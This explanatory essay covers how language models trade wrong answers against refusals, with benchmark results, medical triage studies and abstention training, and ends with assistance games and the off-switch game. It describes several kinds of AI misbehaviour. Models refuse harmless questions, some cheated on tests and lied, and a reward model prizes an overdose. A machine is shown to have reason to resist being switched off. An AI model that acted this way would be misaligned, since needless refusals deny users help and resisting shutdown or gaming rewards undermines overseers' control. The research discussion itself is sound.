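The researchers based the median of 2 on the finding from prospect theory that people weigh losses of money about twice as heavily as equal gains. This is a reasonable convention for a benchmark, but nobody has shown that a typical wrong answer from a chatbot does twice as much harm as a right one does good. The researchers describe C_R, the cost of an unnecessary refusal, as the cost of deferring the question to someone else, such as customer support. The models ranked the errors, but the cost ratio between a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal still depends on human choices.

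### When a model should answer

With these utilities, the best decision about an answerable question follows from the same arithmetic as a referral. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, and refusing is worth −C_R. Answering is at least as good when

p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L).

For an answerable question with L = 14.56 and C_R = 2, the confidence threshold for answering is 12.56 / 15.56, or about 81%. A model that is 75% sure of its answer should refuse, because answering has an expected utility of 0.75 − 0.25 × 14.56 = −2.89, which is worse than the −2 for refusing.

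The price of a refusal changes these thresholds considerably:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold if C_R = 0.5 | Threshold if C_R = 2 | Threshold if C_R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 28% | Always answer | Always answer |
| 4.77 | 74% | 48% | 13% |
| 14.56 | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| 104.74 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers set the cost of a refusal at 2 and the median cost of a wrong answer at 2. Under these settings, a model should attempt any answerable question whose error cost is at or below the median, even if it is almost certainly wrong, because a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. That would be poor advice for most chatbots, and it results from the two settings rather than from the judges' assessments of harm.

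The rule also assumes that the question has an answer, which is not always certain. If there is a 10% chance that the question with L = 14.56 has no proper answer, the required probability that the model's answer is right, assuming a proper answer exists, rises from 81% to about 92%.

### How 20 models performed

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with a short prompt that allowed them to refuse. The overall score, UtilityAUC, is a model's average utility across different limits on how many of its responses count, with the rest replaced by refusals. It runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best.

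| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on answerable questions, 14 percentage points above the older GPT-5. Its utility was slightly lower than GPT-5's because it answered many more of the questions that had no proper answer. The question about the woman with trembling hands gave no diagnosis or medical history, but GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the drug propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer.

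Gemini 3.6 Flash seems to be more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol in general, rather than better at recognizing dangerous questions. It refused to define hearsay, and refused to say what two drinks had in common when the question described both as cocktails. Lei and colleagues found that neither model's losses from unnecessary refusals rose noticeably in fields where errors cost more, so each model seems to have a fairly constant willingness to answer regardless of the stakes. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out ahead largely because half of the benchmark calls for refusal and because wrong answers in some fields are very costly. The ranking changed little for refusal prices between 0.5 and 4, but began to change substantially at higher prices, which favor models like GPT-5.6 Sol.

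More reasoning did not solve the problem. When four models reasoned before responding, their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but their refusals of unanswerable questions fell by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC rose by about 0.03 for one model, fell by 0.06 for another and changed little for the other two.

The researchers also tested two prompts that gave the model a phrase for refusing. One, the refusal hint, told the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The other told it to first assess the consequences of a wrong answer, then be helpful if they were minor and cautious if they were serious.

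| Model | UtilityAUC with no added prompt | With the refusal hint | With the prompt about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The refusal hint helped all four models considerably. The prompt about consequences did better than the hint for only one model and made almost no difference to two. Those two, Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also among the judges whose picks were used to calculate the costs. They could help rank errors in groups of four but gained little from assessing one error at a time before deciding whether to answer.

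Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that models still find it hard to estimate a cost in isolation. That is plausible, since a model that sees four questions together can compare them. But the experiment does not show whether the models estimated the cost badly or estimated it well and failed to use the estimate. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it encourages models to be helpful when little is at stake, while the benchmark rewards refusing any unanswerable question, however trivial. The models also did not know the penalty for refusing, so even a model that judged harm perfectly could have chosen the wrong threshold.

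The models' stated confidence contained useful information that was missing from their decisions about whether to answer. When Lei and colleagues ranked responses by that confidence instead of only by whether the models had answered, UtilityAUC rose in every comparison, by between 0.029 and 0.065. A developer could combine the stated confidence with separately estimated costs and apply the threshold outside the model.

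### Why common tests reward guessing

Models probably answer so readily partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than a refusal, so a model should always guess. The group first made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

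Hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, begin when a model learns to predict text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know." But developers use test scores to choose among models, data and training methods, and replacing bad guesses with refusals can make a model look worse on those tests.

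On a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

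They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). This is Lei and colleagues' rule with no penalty for refusing. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model writes two answers and refuses to answer if they are inconsistent. The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But when the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also raised the other three models' scores.

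In these tests, the question states the penalty for an error, so the models don't have to judge how bad an error is. The models refused more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four had negative scores and would have done better by refusing every question. For example, with a penalty of 3, a model that answers everything and gets 70% right scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. Either the models overestimated their chance of being right or they did not apply the penalty properly, so a model can make poor decisions even when it is told the penalty for an error.

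Real users rarely state a penalty for errors, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on context. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Tests with hidden penalties that vary with the stakes could measure how well models judge the severity of errors. UtilityBench attempts roughly this. Someone still has to set the penalties, and Kalai and colleagues describe assessing different harms as challenging.

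### Have language models solved value specification?

Before language models, many AI safety researchers expected that designers would write an objective for a powerful machine and leave something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, illustrated this with stories about literal-minded servants. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The value specification problem is the problem of putting everything people care about into an objective, including the costs of errors.

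In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He read them as expecting two separate difficulties: writing a function that captures what people value, and getting a machine to pursue it. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, in plain text that anyone could read, so a later model could serve as the function that MIRI had expected to be so hard to write. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

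Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that predicting what people approve of had never seemed the hard part, and that he expected any superintelligence to manage it. In this view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's goals, and making the machine able to predict those values does not put them there. Another critic said that a program could just as easily phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would think that solved the alignment problem.

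The phone call is a weak comparison in one respect. Other participants pointed out that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could draw on everything the system knows. A better objection was that greater knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. The outcome depends on whether training is more likely to produce the intended goal than some other goal that leads to the same behavior during training. Using simplicity to separate preferences from mistakes runs into a similar problem.

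Part of the argument was about who had predicted what, and the texts support more than one reading. Barnett seems right that something important has changed in practice. In 2010, no machine could have ranked 15,000 possible errors in an order that broadly agreed with people's. But Barnett's standard was a function that judges about as well as an average person, and that may not be enough for a machine that searches hard for whatever scores highest. The search may find the rare cases that the function gets wrong, as when a reward model gives its top score to a tenfold overdose.

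Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and wanting also applies to much simpler systems, such as the triage system that has the right cost ratio but keeps its threshold at 0.5. The two UtilityBench judges that gained little from considering consequences before answering may be a mild example, but their results are not evidence that they have goals of their own.

A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behavior, writing that language models not only understand instructions but, unlike the broom, usually carry them out as the user intended. *Alignment is proven tractable* agrees that designers can now convey much of what they mean in ordinary English, but calls the problem tractable rather than solved. The remaining tasks it lists are choosing good values, stopping anything from overriding them, and making them hold up across many situations and long periods. Users can still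 get around a model's values with deliberate tricks called jailbreaks.

Researchers who work on these systems also disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. Jan Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, while noting that some earlier models trained heavily by reinforcement learning had cheated on tests and lied. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned, but titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether models will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, since the models' early training consists largely of human writing.

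Yudkowsky and Soares remain skeptical. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that even an almost perfect copy of human values could turn out badly. For example, a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. They do not expect this particular outcome, but use it to illustrate how much a small omission could matter in a very powerful system.

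When models judge how bad everyday errors are, the more immediate difficulty is weighing conflicting values. Anthropic researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios in which values conflicted, and even models from the same company responded very differently to many of them. The researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities in the written principles they examined. Two models can both correctly identify wrong medical advice as harmful and refusals to help as frustrating, but still differ on how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

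## The error costs implied by language models' own choices

A model's choices may not match its answer when it is asked how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. If it is given patients' symptoms but no information about costs, it will still send some patients to hospital and not others. It therefore behaves as if it had a cost ratio, whether or not it represents one internally. Researchers can estimate that ratio from the model's decisions, much as they estimate a doctor's.

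### Recovering the costs

The main obstacle to inferring error costs from doctors' decisions is that nobody records the risk the doctor had in mind. A language model, however, will give a probability when asked. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, they describe the same patient and ask the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then look for the costs that best explain the decisions, given the probabilities.

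A model that always minimized expected cost would switch sharply from one action to another at its decision thresholds. Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers use a logit model, in which an action with a lower expected cost is more likely but not certain:

P(a) = e^(−L(a)/β) / Σ e^(−L(b)/β).

Here L(a) is the expected cost of action a, the sum runs over all three actions, and β measures how noisy the decisions are. If the disease has probability p, then L is (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing it, p × c_FN for ruling it out and c_D for deferring. Suppose c_FP is 1, c_FN is 5, c_D is 0.5 and β is 1. For a patient with a 30% risk, the three expected costs are 0.7, 1.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives a 37% chance of a diagnosis, a 17% chance of ruling the disease out and a 46% chance of deferral. A computer adjusts the costs until the model's actual decisions are as probable as possible.

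Only the ratios between the costs are identifiable. If we multiply all three costs and β by 10, every L/β stays the same, and so does every probability, so we couldn't tell the two versions apart from any number of decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore set β to 1 and report two ratios, c_FN / c_FP and c_D / c_FP.

The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. When the researchers added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical estimated ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. This suggests that random errors have little effect on the estimates, but consistent errors could still distort them. A model that stated 20% but acted as if the risk were 30% would mislead an observer, as the doctor with the same bias did.

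### Stated costs and fitted costs

The study covers four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The researchers also asked each model to state the error costs, both in general and for particular patients. They then worked out which action would be best under each set of costs, given the model's probabilities, and counted how often the model had taken it.

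| Model | Match with costs stated in general | Match with costs stated for each patient | Match with fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The costs that models stated in general matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%. The models tended to state that a missed disease was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

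Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. The wording of the prompt weakens this conclusion, because it asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not which costs the model was using. A doctor could sincerely recommend a ratio of 10 and still act on a ratio of 4 on a busy ward. The comparison also favors the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions used in the comparison. Even so, a hospital that relied on the cost ratio one of these models stated would often have been wrong about what the model would do.

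Some models deferred in nearly every case, which makes the fitted cost of deferral almost zero. Their decisions are easy to predict but provide little evidence about the implied cost of a missed disease relative to a false alarm. When the cost of deferral is low enough, always deferring is the best policy at almost any ratio of those two error costs.

The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. When the researchers repeated each model's probability back to it before asking for a decision, the models deferred less often, even though they had received no new medical information. The new fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of decisions. A fitted ratio therefore describes a model together with a prompt, just as a radiologist's ratio may describe the hospital's incentives as well as the radiologist.

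### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to state the costs in the prompt. They tried several sets of costs and fitted the models' decisions again. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. For example, if a model started at a ratio of 2 and the costs in the prompt had a ratio of 8, its new ratio might be 4, 16 or even 1.

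GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target more often than the other models, but it still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings, and when it moved in the right direction, it often didn't move far enough. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

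The researchers also tried to change only the facts, by giving the models accurate probabilities. If each model had replaced its probabilities and kept its costs, the fitted costs should have predicted which models would benefit most, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also allowed the implied costs to change, although they estimated that change from the same decisions. Supplying a probability can therefore also change how a model trades one error against another, so a designer can't assume that a language model will keep facts and values separate.

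### Emergency triage

In early 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives medical advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases and found that it did not send the patient to an emergency department in more than half of the clear emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

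The service might have failed to recognize the emergencies, or it might have recognized them and set too high a threshold for referral. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to find out which. They compared the published results with the behavior of GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service, and of newer models such as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. As in the diagnosis study, they asked the models for probabilities and decisions separately.

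The main comparison uses 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with unnecessary referral rates of 12% to 28%. A model with the worst rate in both ranges would still have missed about 29 fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, while making about 92 more unnecessary referrals. That is an improvement for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than roughly three times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

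Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, were good at telling which patients were at higher risk. On a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.95 and 0.99. If we picked one emergency and one other case at random, each model would give the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. This suggests much of the difference came from how the models turned probabilities into decisions.

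The effect of stating a cost ratio in the prompt supports that explanation. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals.

That last detail also shows that the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Lowering a threshold normally refers more patients with emergencies and more without. If a system catches more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals, its earlier decisions were probably not following any single threshold. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that it may not have acted on one consistent set of costs.

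The researchers also could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and its instructions, safeguards and exact settings are not public. Of the models compared, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed best with the service's published decisions, which is some evidence that it was the right stand-in. The researchers say they aimed to understand the role of priorities, not to audit ChatGPT Health.

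Another limitation is the small number of emergencies. Each scenario appeared in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies seem to come from only four scenarios. A larger comparison, with 1,248 cases, also counted patients who needed urgent attention but perhaps not an emergency department. The models ranked these patients less well, scoring 0.88 to 0.94. Stating a ratio of 5 or 10 raised GPT-5-mini's catch rate by roughly 30%.

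#### Defaults that nobody chose

The researchers used the larger set to estimate the cost ratio for 18 configurations (six models, each at three levels of reasoning). When the prompt gave no costs, all of them weighted missed emergencies more heavily than unnecessary referrals, some moderately and others strongly. The ratio varied with both the model and the level of reasoning. A hospital that switched to a newer model, or turned down the reasoning to save money, could therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

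A model with a cautious-looking ratio can still produce incautious results, because the researchers calculate the ratio from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model refers patients when it estimates their risk at 20% or more, which implies a ratio of 4. If 60% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk actually need emergency care, the ratio calculated from the true risk is only about 0.7. This is a practical concern because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated.

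They also stated cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 and checked which ratio each model then used. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned first, but otherwise barely adjusted their ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

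A hospital could instead apply the threshold outside the model. It would choose a cost ratio, have clinicians review a modest number of local cases, and find the cutoff on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. This partly makes up for poor calibration. If patients to whom the model assigns 20% are usually emergencies, the chosen cutoff will be lower. The cutoff stops working well if the relationship between stated and true risk changes, so the hospital would have to repeat the process from time to time.

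### When stated costs have little effect

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They asked four older open models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, using 11 cost ratios and three ways of wording them. They could recover both the patient's risk and which error the prompt had described as worse from the models' internal activity, but the models usually failed to combine this information into the right decision. The output responded correctly to the size of the cost in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. More often, a larger number pushed the output in the same direction whichever error it referred to.

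Models also tend to ignore penalties for wrong answers to ordinary questions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, score 0 for abstaining and lose points for a wrong answer, with the penalty varied from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and their rate of wrong answers hardly changed as the penalty rose.

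A high abstention rate would not prove that a model was following the penalty either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on questions that came with a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But when Moon kept the line and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, which shows that the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold.

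Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they did not have to judge their own accuracy. They still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Several differences may explain why the triage results were so much better. The triage prompt included the cost of each error and an instruction to minimize expected cost, and the model only had to answer yes or no. A model answering a factual question has to produce an answer, judge how likely that answer is to be right and apply the penalty, all in one reply. The best triage results also came from newer or larger models, or from models that reasoned before answering.

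When a model does not apply the penalty itself, a program can apply it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used models' stated confidence to calculate whether answering was worthwhile at each penalty, then enforced the result. This improved the models' scores substantially, whereas telling them to use their confidence changed almost nothing. The method depends on good calibration. When Moon adjusted a model's confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another, an outside threshold of 75% did worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

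### Whether models use their confidence

A model can ignore a stated penalty and still use its confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic.

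GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, that threshold implies a penalty of about 3.3 points for a wrong answer. The prompt contributed to this figure by warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

A correlation could arise if something else affected both confidence and abstention, so the researchers tested for cause and effect by altering the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it considered a question. They added or subtracted a pattern of activity that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most, and on 7.0% when they raised it the most. About two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the real options and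 the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence.

The researchers then told the models to answer only when their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely one always had a probability of at least 25%, and a model following that instruction would never have abstained.

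Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such departures reflect implicit costs, with each model giving different weights to errors and unnecessary abstentions. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a simple failure to follow instructions. Under the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers generated, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

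### Noticing that a cost is missing

If nobody has specified the costs, a cautious system could say so instead of silently using its default. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small Gemma and Qwen models can do this, and whether they can decide properly when all the costs are specified. The models have 2 to 12 billion parameters, a size that an organization might run on its own computers to keep data private. The tests covered 20 subjects, ranging from loan defaults to machine failures.

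When the prompt stated both costs and the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Choosing randomly between the two possible actions would have produced a contradiction half the time. The stated probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned payoffs, although the evidence had not changed. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced contradictions in the larger models, to 5–8% in three of them.

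The researchers then withheld one or both costs from half the cases. In one case, the model has to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has failed every first-year course. The complete version states the cost of providing support unnecessarily and the cost of missing a student who drops out. The incomplete version replaces the first cost with a sentence saying that the support takes about 45 minutes. The model had to report whether the false positive cost, the false negative cost, both or neither were missing.

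Without reasoning or extra training, the models gave the right answer in 11% to 43% of cases. A model that always replied that nothing was missing would have scored 50%.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised this to 85% for one of the six models and to between 93% and 99.7% for the others. For complete cases, the training examples paired each model's own original probability with the action implied by that probability and the stated costs. The training therefore taught a procedure rather than correcting the models' knowledge of loans or students. The models applied the procedure well to new subjects, but less well when the payoffs were presented in new ways.

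A model trained both to check whether the two costs were present and to make the decision became worse at deciding. The researchers got better results by giving these jobs to separate models, with the second deciding only when both costs were present. For five of the six models, this arrangement gave the right result, including the right decision where one was possible, in 88% to 99% of cases.

Noticing that a cost is missing is much easier than inferring it. The model only has to check whether the prompt contains a certain kind of statement, and the researchers know the correct answer because they removed the statement themselves. If a prompt says only that missing a student who drops out costs 1,000, a model could detect every time that the cost of unnecessary support is missing and still have no idea what that cost is, because it can't be derived from the first.

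The training even discourages a model from guessing costs. A person might use the 45 minutes to estimate the value of an advisor's time and conclude that unnecessary support costs little. A language model that can rank errors by severity could probably make a similar estimate, but the benchmark treats the 45 minutes as irrelevant and counts a decision based on it as a mistake. That makes sense if a hospital wants to set every cost itself, but people rarely state costs in everyday requests, and a model that stopped whenever one was missing would be little use to them.

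### Training with penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also build error costs into training. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually encourages guessing, just as common tests do. Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained models with a reward like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, in which a wrong answer loses points and "I don't know" does not. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than about 91% confident. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule that sets the confidence threshold directly. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

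Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems, using a different penalty for each copy. The last two columns below show what three of these copies would score per question if users faced an error cost of 1 or 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
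| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers by about three quarters, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems, many of which it could have solved. Which of the three settings is best depends on how bad errors are for the people using the model.

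The models learned to abstain selectively. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easier ones, and its wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. A model trained with a penalty of 10 at one stage abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, before it learned that it could answer most of them safely. With a penalty of 20, the model came to abstain on every puzzle and never started answering again.

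The researchers also tried to train one model for all purposes by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. This model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained throughout on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. The separately trained models were more useful in combination. When the most cautious model answers first and each model passes the problems it declines to a less cautious one, the group gets 90% of the mathematics problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. A majority vote among 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty gets 91%.

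## Acting while the costs are uncertain

A system often has to act while several cost ratios are still possible. It can choose the action that is best on average across those ratios, or it can first ask someone which ratio is right.

Suppose a triage system estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of an emergency. An unnecessary referral costs 1. A missed emergency costs either 1 or 9, and the system assigns each value a 50% probability.

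| | If a missed emergency costs 1 | If it costs 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do not refer | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Ask, then take the better action | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A system that has to act at once should refer the patient, at an average cost of 0.8. If it can get a truthful answer first, the average cost falls to 0.5, so asking is worthwhile if the staff time and delay cost less than 0.3.

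Asking about the cost is useful only if the answer could change the decision. The two possible costs imply decision thresholds of 50% and 10%, so the system should refer a patient with a 60% risk and send home a patient with a 5% risk whatever the answer is. Asking has the most value, about 0.33, for a patient with a one-in-six risk. At that risk, a system that cannot ask has no reason to prefer either action.

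The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slightly different rule, in which an agent asks a question when the expected information gain (how much uncertainty the answer should remove) exceeds the cost of the interaction. By that measure, the question is as valuable for the patient at 60% as for the patient at 20%, although it can help only the patient at 20%.

The survey also distinguishes asking from deferring, because an agent that asks keeps control of the decision. Asking can take much less of a clinician's time, since every deferred case needs their attention, while one answer about costs can serve all later patients of the same kind. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients with a 20% risk in a year, the answer saves 300 units.

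### Machines that are unsure of the objective

A system that can't ask anyone could replace the two possible costs with their average, 5, and make the same decisions. This may be why AI researchers long paid little attention to uncertainty about objectives. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that averaging is no longer valid when the system can get more evidence about the objective. Averaging discards the difference between the possible costs, which the system needs to judge whether asking is worthwhile.

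To study Russell's proposal for machines that start out unsure what people want, researchers use a model called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ stands for whatever the machine does not know about the person's goals. In the triage example, θ would be the cost ratio. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible.

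A machine can share a person's reward function without pursuing the same things for itself. As Rohin Shah explains in a summary of this research, the reward can depend on whether the person drinks coffee, regardless of whether the robot does.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them. In an assistance game, a person can also choose actions that teach the system. A doctor who wanted a triage system to learn a cost ratio quickly could start with borderline patients, because her decisions about them reveal the most about the ratio.

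### The off-switch game

A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. Quanta Magazine illustrates their model with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Harriet knows the booking's value to her, U, but Robbie does not. Robbie can book the room without asking, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell Harriet its plan and wait for her to allow the booking or switch Robbie off.

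Suppose Robbie thinks that U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits and Harriet decides correctly, she allows the booking only when U is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting is better by 8 because Harriet prevents a bad booking 40% of the time, and a bad booking loses 20 on average.

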